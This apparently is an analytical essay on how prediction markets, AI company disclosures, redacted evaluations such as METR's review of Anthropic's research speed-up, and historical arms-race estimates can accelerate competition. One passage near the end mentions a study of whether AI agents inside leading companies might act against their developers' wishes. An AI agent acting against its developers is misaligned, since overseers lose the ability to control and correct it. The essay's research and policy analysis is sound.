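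Apart from the firing, the evidence is circumstantial. New accounts sometimes win by luck, and analysts who look for suspicious winners will find some. But a rival doesn't need proof to act on a suspicion. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that some trading bots already look for patterns of possible insider trading and alert other traders, and a competitor could use the same tools. Leaks can be serious in other fields too. Landymore's *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (2026) describes a military example.

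The known leaks about AI mostly concern launches, and they came days or hours ahead. Forty hours' warning might let a rival move up its own launch, perhaps by cutting short the last tests, but it wouldn't help the rival build a model. A leak about a training breakthrough, months before any release, would matter much more.

So far, leaking that kind of news has offered little profit. On Polymarket, the contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 had attracted $78,000 of trading by mid-2026, with $9,139 of liquidity, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. An insider betting a large sum would have moved the price before making much. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had attracted $1.82 million. That contract concerns who is ahead, which the race models suggest is often more dangerous to reveal.

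Companies and regulators have since tightened the rules. According to The Information, more companies are making sure that their bans on trading with confidential information cover prediction markets. Polymarket now bars users from trading on contracts where they may hold confidential information or could influence the outcome. Kalshi plans to make some users disclose their employer, PYMNTS reports. In February 2026, the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), warned about misuse of nonpublic information, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. From January 29, 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

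In June the CFTC also proposed a public-interest test for contracts. Akin Gump's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets* lists information leakage among the risks the agency would weigh. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the final rule, approved on December 4, covers contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts. A contract on the next model release doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

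If the rules work, prices will reveal less about companies' progress and will probably become less accurate, since some of their accuracy came from traders who already knew the answer.

### Any model, or which company?

Forecasters can ask when any model will do something dangerous, or which company's model will do it first. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* takes the first approach, covering any AI that can "meaningfully improve the ability of non-expert humans" to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks or develop biological or nuclear weapons. In 2025, its four traders put the chance of such a system existing by January 2027 at 75%. A government can use that estimate to prepare without developers learning anything from it about their rivals.

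Forecasting questions that name companies reveal more than questions about the whole industry. Suppose forecasters see a 40% chance that some company will automate AI research by 2028: 25% that company A will do it first, 10% that B will and 5% that any other company will. The company forecasts add up to the general one, so they provide the same information and also show how forecasters rank the companies. B learns that outsiders think it is well behind, and A learns that it may have room to be careful.

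Naming companies in a real-money market also lets their employees bet on their own projects. Employees who know that their project has stalled can profit by betting against it, so the price may reveal failures as well as breakthroughs.

The ranking can easily be wrong. Three people put Anthropic's report of CBRN level 4 in October 2027, while one person's estimate on Metaculus' *Date that Google reports an AI reached CBRN uplift level 1* (2025) was later than June 2036. Someone who trusted both estimates would think Google was about a decade behind. Both questions also depend on what the companies report, so a company that tests or discloses less looks slower than it is.

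Unclear wording can also mislead readers about what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute's first panel survey asked what share of panelists would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, but its report presented the answers as the chances of those scenarios. The two can differ, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the other panelists to call it rapid, would answer 20% for rapid progress while believing it had no chance. The institute corrected the report, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

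Conditional questions carry a different risk. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated how much AI progress would accelerate if models achieved certain test results. Regulators can use answers like these to decide which results should cause alarm, but developers can also use them to decide which results are worth aiming for, even if the answers don't mention a date or a company.

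## What AI companies disclose about approaching milestones

AI companies can look up results that outside forecasters have to guess, so a rival has more reason to listen to a company's statement about how close it is to a milestone than to a prediction website's forecast. Companies have worried for years that their releases and announcements could set off a race, and OpenAI once commissioned forecasts of that effect.

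### The forecasts behind GPT-4's release

The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI released in early 2023 with GPT-4, then its most capable language model, describes a concern about "acceleration risk", which covers falling safety standards, the spread of bad norms and the earlier arrival of advanced AI. To estimate this risk before the release, OpenAI recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and marketing of GPT-4 would affect specific signs of a race.

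The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4 by another six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of the risk of acceleration, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the further delay. It did not explain that decision in the GPT-4 system card. On publicity, it wrote that recent experience had shown the limits of quiet launches, especially when a model can do something new that anyone can try. It was probably referring to ChatGPT, which it had released four months earlier as a "research preview".

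This is weak evidence that publicity speeds up a race. OpenAI published the direction of the predicted effects but not their size, and called the method experimental. Nobody can check the predictions, because GPT-4 was released only once. The forecasters were also judging publicity for a working product rather than for a forecast.

The company also expected that GPT-4's main effect abroad would be to raise demand for competing products, so the most likely result was more competitors.

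A footnote in the card quotes OpenAI's promise, in its charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with good values and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI can keep this promise only if it has a forecast of the other project's success that it believes. A rival that hides its progress, perhaps to avoid encouraging competitors, also makes OpenAI less likely to stop competing.

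### Cards, reports, targets and thresholds

Leading developers now usually publish a system card with each major model, including its results on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which can cover models it never releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the risk report of August 14, 2026 described the situation up to July 15 and disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic disclosed in the 186-page report that it could have withheld, assuming it hadn't silently left out the worst.

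Companies sometimes publish internal figures outside these documents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced about eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures and that they appeared days after the company had filed to go public.

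Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the code figure and standard economic models to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Analysts at a rival company could do the same calculation and would learn how much the agents were helping but not how Anthropic used them.

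The best-known public targets are OpenAI's dates for an automated research intern, which it says it now has, and for a full automated researcher by March 2028. Rivals will find the second target easier to believe now that OpenAI says it has met the first. Dated targets also raise a safety concern. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) advises developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about releasing a model on a particular date, because they may need to stop if tests go badly. Although OpenAI's deadline is a goal rather than a promise, managers who have used it to raise money may still be reluctant to postpone it.

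Companies can also forecast when they will reach a capability threshold. Anthropic has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's models meet it when two conditions hold:

- Overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
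- The cause is plausibly AI doing the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In a securities filing at the start of November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A competitor should probably take this very short-term forecast more seriously than an executive's essay, because a company can be sued for misleading investors. The filing isn't a sign that Anthropic is about to slow down, though. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow or pause only if other leading labs verifiably did the same.

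### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Their main requirements apply to companies that develop the most advanced, or "frontier," models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both states require these companies to publish a safety framework, which in California must explain how the company judges whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe. California also requires them to publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York.

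SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's law also allows redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety.

Neither law requires forecasts, so a developer that expects to automate AI research next spring doesn't have to say so. California's public risk summaries are tied to releases, and a company would probably use its first automated researcher internally for a while before releasing it. The developer has to send state officials summaries of the risks from such internal use, but the public might not hear about the milestone until months after the company reached it.

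The trade secret exception covers most of what a competitor would want, since a secret method for speeding up research is valuable almost by definition. It also allows a company to withhold the evidence that would let outsiders judge its claims.

### What test results can give away

Tests of dangerous abilities can help to spread those abilities. Shevlane and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, Clark and Christiano, worry that results showing that a model makes a new kind of attack possible could persuade a government to invest in a weapons programme. They also worry that somebody else could train a model on the test questions.

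They also warn about *elicitation techniques* (the prompts, extra training and other methods evaluators use to bring out what a model can do). Someone with bad intentions and a similar model could use the same techniques. They recommend particular caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop.

The GPT-4 system card describes how a tester connected the model to chemistry databases and purchasing tools, and the model found a purchasable alternative to a known compound. The card lists the tools and warns that the approach could also work for dangerous compounds, but it uses a leukaemia drug as its example. The list probably revealed little, since plenty of people were already connecting language models to other software. A company that published an equally general description of how it had automated AI research might reveal much more, because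 few rivals would already know how to do it.

Shevlane and colleagues treat the effect on competitors as a separate hazard. A model that does well on tests of dangerous abilities is usually more capable in general, so rivals can learn from results shared before a release what product is coming and how far behind they are. They may then rush their own releases or cut back on safety work to catch up. The paper cites the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues for this, so it applies existing theory and doesn't add independent evidence.

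The paper suggests that developers promptly tell each other about unexpected problems with a model's goals or behaviour, normally with only a rough outline of how they trained it. They would report dangerous abilities only when a model passed a threshold, which they could set high, and would withhold further details until release.

A high threshold reveals less because the company makes one announcement instead of publishing a series of scores. Suppose the threshold on some test is 80 out of 100. If the leader publishes scores of 40, 50 and 60 in successive months, a rival can extrapolate and expect 80 two months later. If the leader publishes nothing until it reaches 80, neither the rival nor a government that needs those two months to prepare can make that forecast. So the rule suits exchanges between competitors better than warnings to the public. Shevlane and colleagues also want public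 reporting, including some tests that laypeople can follow, so that the risks become common knowledge.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far of a company approaching automated AI research. Anthropic had given METR's staff access to internal data from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

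METR's evaluators saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, measurements from training runs, and the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR saying that they also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform. A rival would have valued those private forecasts far more than anything on a prediction website. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes, so it relied on Anthropic's records and what the staff said.

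Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they were very uncertain about the figure.

| What was estimated | Best estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks, compared with the earlier period | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
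| Pace according to benchmarks, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same, under other methods of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |
| Share of the speed-up caused by AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain" |

The benchmark estimate uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. At 1.9 times the old rate, scores rise as much in one year as they previously did in nearly two.

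The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumed spread of task difficulty could move the estimate almost anywhere between no speed-up and a tripling, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was.

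The scores of newer, unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic's Mythos model brought a single jump with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue this. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with other trend lines and found that a jump combined with a smaller lasting speed-up, to 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fitted quite well. Outsiders have too few data points to decide easily between these accounts.

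METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. This was a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on the share.

The 80% refers to the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not to all of its progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would be about 1.2. AI would then be making Anthropic about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2), rather than twice as fast.

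### Two versions of the August report

METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less confident of this because its models were nearing the top of its most concrete tests.

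The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

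The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to Anthropic's threshold, which is also a doubling. A reader of the public version could reasonably have thought that the company was some distance from that threshold, whereas METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Fear of helping competitors doesn't explain this choice of words very well. A rival would probably not act differently on learning that the figure was 1.97 rather than, say, 1.7, though a legislator might well. Anthropic may just have been cautious, because it believed its estimate was probably too high, and newspapers tend to drop the caveats when they quote a precise number.

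In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it also had results from its own later tests.

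That report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic hadn't published. Readers are less likely to notice when a company leaves out evidence than when it redacts text.

### What the redactions removed

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its own conclusions depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information they concealed.

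Mowshowitz says the missing material included METR's analysis of what might stop progress from speeding up further. According to Cotra, it also included METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the speed-up.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on X. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check, but said that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their work. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

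Anthropic kept the methods secret but let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Even without the methods, that finding is useful to a competitor as evidence of what is feasible and who is ahead. It indicates that AI can greatly speed up a leading company's research, that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the doubling, and that Anthropic in particular is moving fast.

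Competitors can infer more from the headline than is obvious at first. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used it to estimate how much AI was helping individual researchers. If better methods and extra computing power each used to supply half of all progress, doubling the total while computing power grows as before requires better methods to supply three times as much as they did. Cotra's own range is two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour.

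Because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra guesses the current figure is about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. A rival could therefore use the headline to estimate, very roughly, what it could gain by automating its own research.

Still, the redactions probably protected the more dangerous information. OpenAI already has an automated research intern and its own data on how much it helps, so it can't have learned much from the headline. Learning which parts of training Anthropic had automated, and what had failed, could save even a leading rival months of experiments. The headline is more likely to influence investors, or governments without a frontier project, but they couldn't do much with the methods.

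Secrecy mostly hinders people who want to know whether the speed-up will continue. The missing analysis of bottlenecks bears directly on that question, and therefore on forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's, which changed largely because of this assessment. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

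### Safety or sales

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was planning to go public later that month, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Investors would be pleased to read that an independent group had found Anthropic's progress twice as fast as before, and they wouldn't want competitors to learn its methods.

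This motive is hard to separate from concern about the race, because a method that would speed up a rival is also worth money to Anthropic. The company could have published much the same report whichever motive was stronger.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* rules out at least one simpler explanation, that AI companies redact whatever might embarrass them. The report examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Except where it noted otherwise, no company had held back anything important to the conclusions. The subject could easily have embarrassed all four companies, but the findings would have been little help to anyone building a faster model. The November finding was awkward for Anthropic too, since on September 12, in the middle of METR's visit, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called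 on the industry to slow down. This suggests that Anthropic redacted information because it was useful to competitors, as the company said. It doesn't show whether Anthropic wants to avoid speeding up competitors because of the danger or because it would lose sales.

Brinsa is more concerned about timing than motive. If each model helps build the next, outsiders would need to step in during the months between a company making an advance and disclosing it, and those months may soon be long enough for the company to develop another generation of models.

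Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. That seems right for publication, since a company that had to publish everything an evaluator saw would probably stop inviting evaluators. Mowshowitz also wants the US Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland office, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White described the material as "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could speed up other developers. White also called the loss of outside verification a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

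The argument that disclosure would speed up competitors is weaker against letting a few legislators read the information in confidence than against publishing it. Competitors would learn nothing unless someone leaked it, and Anthropic had already shared the same information with METR's staff. A parliamentary committee is a riskier place for technical secrets than a small evaluation group, and its members might want to quote what they had read. But the letter didn't offer them a closed briefing or a fuller summary either.

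## Public estimates of rivals' progress in past arms races

AI companies may keep their records private for decades, but governments have opened many of their records from past arms races, so historians can compare what politicians told the public about a rival with what the rival had. In 1909, around 1960 and again in the early 1980s, alarming public estimates of a rival's progress came shortly before a burst of spending, but in 1963 an American president's forecast came before a treaty.

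### The British naval scare of 1909

HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made every older battleship look obsolete, including the many that Britain owned. The historian Sondhaus observes that people began counting dreadnoughts much as they later counted nuclear warheads. Germany's published fleet laws set out how many ships it should have by 1920, so the uncertainty was about how fast it would build them.

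On March 16, 1909, Britain's navy minister, Reginald McKenna, told the House of Commons that Germany would complete 13 dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of nine, and possibly four more by April 1912, according to a cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. His main evidence was that Germany had ordered four ships of its 1909 programme the previous autumn, ahead of schedule. He admitted that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building. The Spectator (1909) found the official counts so "confused" and "tentative" that it declined to go through them.

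Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, gave higher figures. The Spectator reported that he expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's ten in December 1910, and thought it could have at least 21, and perhaps 25, by July 1912. He believed Germany had already laid down four additional ships in November. McKenna interrupted to say he doubted part of this.

McKenna made the estimate public because he needed it to win over MPs on his own side. His government had promised to spend less on arms and more on social reform, and many of these MPs meant to vote against the increase. According to the cable, the speech shook most of them. Like the firm just below the threshold for entering a race, they could reverse their decision after a small change of belief.

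The naval budget provided for four dreadnoughts, and four more if Britain needed them. The opposition wanted all eight at once, and its supporters chanted "We want eight, and we won't wait". In July the government agreed to all eight. New Zealand and Australia each paid for another ship. The next year's naval budget was £40.6 million, which McKenna himself called "gigantic" in Hansard (1910), the record of parliamentary debates.

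Germany had assured Britain that it would not speed up its programme and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. In August 1909 an MP asked the foreign secretary whether he still accepted that this assurance was made in good faith, according to Hansard. The assurance was accurate. Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service at the start of April 1912, compared with the 17 McKenna had feared by then, and 13 at the end of the year. McKenna was right that Germany had ordered ships early, but it didn't finish them correspondingly early.

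The estimate probably didn't cause the whole order of eight ships. The Admiralty had already asked for six, and Winston Churchill, who opposed the larger programme in cabinet, later recalled that those who wanted to economise had offered four. If the cabinet would otherwise have settled on four to six, the scare added two to four ships. Some of those had another justification, because Austria-Hungary and Italy were planning dreadnoughts too. An effect on Germany is harder to find. Germany next enlarged its fleet law in 1912, after a crisis over Morocco.

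### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear bomb to the United States. That December, according to a CIA history (1975), American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might even be a crash programme. They thought the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1961. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a review of six decades of nuclear forecasts, puts the actual number at four.

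The agencies later lowered their forecasts but disagreed about how far. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists each agency's forecast from a year earlier. The highest came from the Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs, and the lowest from the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money.

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in mid-1961 |
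|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | Up to 500 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate (for that month) | 10 to 25 |
| Later count | Yusuf | 4 |

These estimates were secret, but much of the alarm reached the public. In December 1957 the *Washington Post* described the Gaither report, a classified study that warned of a growing Soviet threat. The columnist Joseph Alsop printed forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, and Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, accused the government of understating the danger. One of Symington's informants was an executive at Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile. President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the highest figures, but he couldn't easily answer his critics because part of his evidence came from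 secret spy-plane flights.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. The head of the CIA briefed him in July on the differing estimates, but Kennedy kept talking about a gap. Historians debate whether he ignored the doubts because the issue was so useful to him, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*.

On September 21, 1961, US intelligence agencies drew on satellite photographs, intercepted communications and agents' reports to cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented, arguing in part that an aggressive Soviet foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability" (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, 1961). But the Soviet leaders were bluffing, using propaganda to encourage people to believe in a large ICBM force. They had apparently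 decided around 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one.

The United States was actually well ahead. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* lists 42 American ICBMs and 80 missiles on submarines at the end of June 1961. McNamara knew by then that the Soviet build-up was "deliberately paced, not a crash program". He still recommended having 900 Minuteman ICBMs in fixed silos and another 100 on mobile launchers by 1967.

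The missile gap may still have contributed to this build-up, even though McNamara asked for a thousand missiles after learning how few the Soviets had. He was planning for the Soviet force of 1967, which he could only forecast. His list of targets for that year included 400 to 1,100 hardened missile sites, although he wrote that there was no evidence yet that the Soviets were hardening any. In a 1967 speech he said that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed to build such a large arsenal.

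Kennedy expanded the missile programmes in the spring of 1961, before satellites had settled whether the missile gap existed. He had campaigned on the gap, so it would have been awkward for him to build less than Eisenhower had planned. The estimates therefore probably caused a substantial part of the build-up, though nobody can say how many missiles. Rivalry between the military services and the wish to stay ahead of the Soviet Union explain much of the rest.

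The corrected estimate also helped to limit the build-up. The Air Force wanted 2,300 fixed Minuteman missiles and 300 mobile ones. Its plans and the Navy's would together have cost about $10 billion more over five years than McNamara's. He argued that the extra weapons would destroy few additional targets. Even if the Air Force's forecast for 1964 proved right, he said, the two countries would only be equal in ICBMs. The United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles, all of them in silos.

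Correcting the public record may also have carried a risk. In an October 1961 speech, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, publicly described how far behind the Soviet Union was. The next year the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, and some historians think he was partly trying to make up for the exposed weakness. That would fit the race models in which a hostile rival takes more risks when it is far behind. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up in ICBMs.

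### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign delegations to a conference in Tokyo about a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. The planned machines would reason logically and understand human speech. Multinational Monitor (1984) put the cost at $450 million, most of it to come from Japanese companies. The plan set a target, but many foreign readers treated it as a forecast that Japan would soon lead the world in computing.

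The delegations went home with that impression, according to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. They also concluded that Japan had a better way of organising industrial research. The European Commission responded by setting up the ESPRIT research programme, and Britain set up its own, Alvey. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which concentrated on the areas the Japanese had chosen. The US Defense Department started the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose aims included tanks that could navigate by themselves.

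Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion over a decade, Alvey about £350 million, and the first phase of ESPRIT about 1.5 billion European currency units. Together, the three responses cost several times as much as Japan's original Fifth Generation plan.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a public announcement bringing in competitors. The consortium copied Japan's research agenda, and *Project START* states that the consortium, ESPRIT and Alvey "emerged as a response to this challenge". But each programme also had other causes. European companies and universities had little contact across borders, and most of their researchers looked to the United States for technical leadership, so European governments had reason to act anyway. The Defense Department had military uses in mind.

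The Japanese project ended in 1992 without making Japan the leader. Its researchers had built specialised machines for logical reasoning, but ordinary computers became cheaper and faster so quickly that few customers wanted anything else. The Western programmes also missed many of their goals. Although the Japanese plan largely failed, it had led governments to spend a great deal of money, because they had to respond years before anyone could know how it would turn out.

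All this spending probably did not bring advanced AI much closer. Much of the AI work relied on rules and logic written by people, whereas today's leading systems learn from data. The plan drew in competitors, but there is little sign that it made dangerous capabilities arrive earlier. Its most lasting effect in Europe may have been to make joint programmes between companies and universities the standard way for governments to fund research.

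### Kennedy's warning about the spread of the bomb

On March 21, 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy answered that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world where as many as 25 countries had the bomb.

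Kennedy's public figures were much more alarming than the secret ones. In February, according to Yusuf, McNamara had told him that at least eight more countries might get the bomb within a decade. McNamara had also rated how much each country wanted it, but Kennedy left that out. In June the intelligence agencies named eight countries that could afford a nuclear force, but wrote that only China had started a weapons programme. They concluded in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) that there would "not be widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons over the next 10 years".

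The secret estimate would also have been more useful to a government that wanted a bomb. It gave the cost of a minimal programme up to the first test, $140 million to $180 million, and the number of years each country would probably need. Kennedy gave no costs and did not say which countries might build a bomb. He warned the public of the danger without revealing much about how feasible a bomb was.

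In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and nuclear-armed countries promised not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

By 1975 only six countries had tested a nuclear device, though Israel probably had untested weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) still counts just nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026. Kennedy's forecast may therefore have been self-defeating, like the invented forecast that delays a milestone by causing alarm. It was also conditional, so he may have been right that 15 or 20 countries would have had the bomb by 1975 if nobody had acted.

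But governments were acting against nuclear proliferation before Kennedy spoke. Ireland started proposing UN resolutions against it in 1958, as the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) notes. A memorandum from Kennedy's national security adviser, Bundy (1962), shows that the president authorised talks with the Soviet government four months before the press conference. By February 1963 the US secretary of state was briefing the French ambassador on his discussions with the Soviet ambassador. Kennedy was defending a policy he already had, and he pointed out that any test ban would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

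China's first bomb test, in October 1964, then did more than his forecast to make the problem urgent. President Johnson appointed a committee under Gilpatric to study the spread of nuclear weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* warned that the world was approaching "a point of no return". It called for a treaty and for pressure on countries including India, Israel and West Germany. The committee also thought that the Soviet Union probably shared America's interest in stopping the spread, because several of its neighbours might build the bomb.

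Many countries might not have built nuclear weapons even without a treaty, some because they relied on American protection. Arms Control Wonk (2009) observes that dire predictions have a poor record, especially for countries with close security ties to Washington. Similarly, the 1963 intelligence estimate said that West Germany would become more interested in its own bomb if it came to doubt that its allies would use theirs to defend it. Cost also mattered. A crude bomb was fairly cheap, but France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, most of it for military purposes.

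Forecasters also tended to assume that a country able to build the bomb would build it. Yusuf quotes the British politician Denis Healey, who wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability, although Canada had already done so. In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policymakers continued to share a view of nuclear history that limited the policies they could imagine.

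Forecasts made after the treaty existed offer a rough way to tell a self-defeating forecast from an ordinary overestimate. In 1975, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentives to develop nuclear explosives. Only two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build weapons, and South Africa later gave them up. Because the CIA already knew about the treaty when it made the list, this points towards overestimation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the United States pressed some of the other countries, such as Taiwan and South Korea, to stop.

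Kennedy's forecast may have made an existing policy easier to defend in public, but the treaty owed more to a fear that Washington and Moscow already shared. Few states have nuclear weapons in good part because of alliances and because some countries never much wanted the bomb, though the treaty probably helped too. The secret 1963 estimate had predicted that such an agreement would inhibit even some countries that refused to sign, and would strengthen opponents of the bomb in those countries.

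### Why three estimates led to building and one to talks

| Case | What the public heard about | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval scare | Germany catching up | 13 to 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912 | 9 |
| Missile gap | A Soviet lead | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 |
| Fifth Generation | A coming Japanese lead | World leadership in about ten years | No lead |
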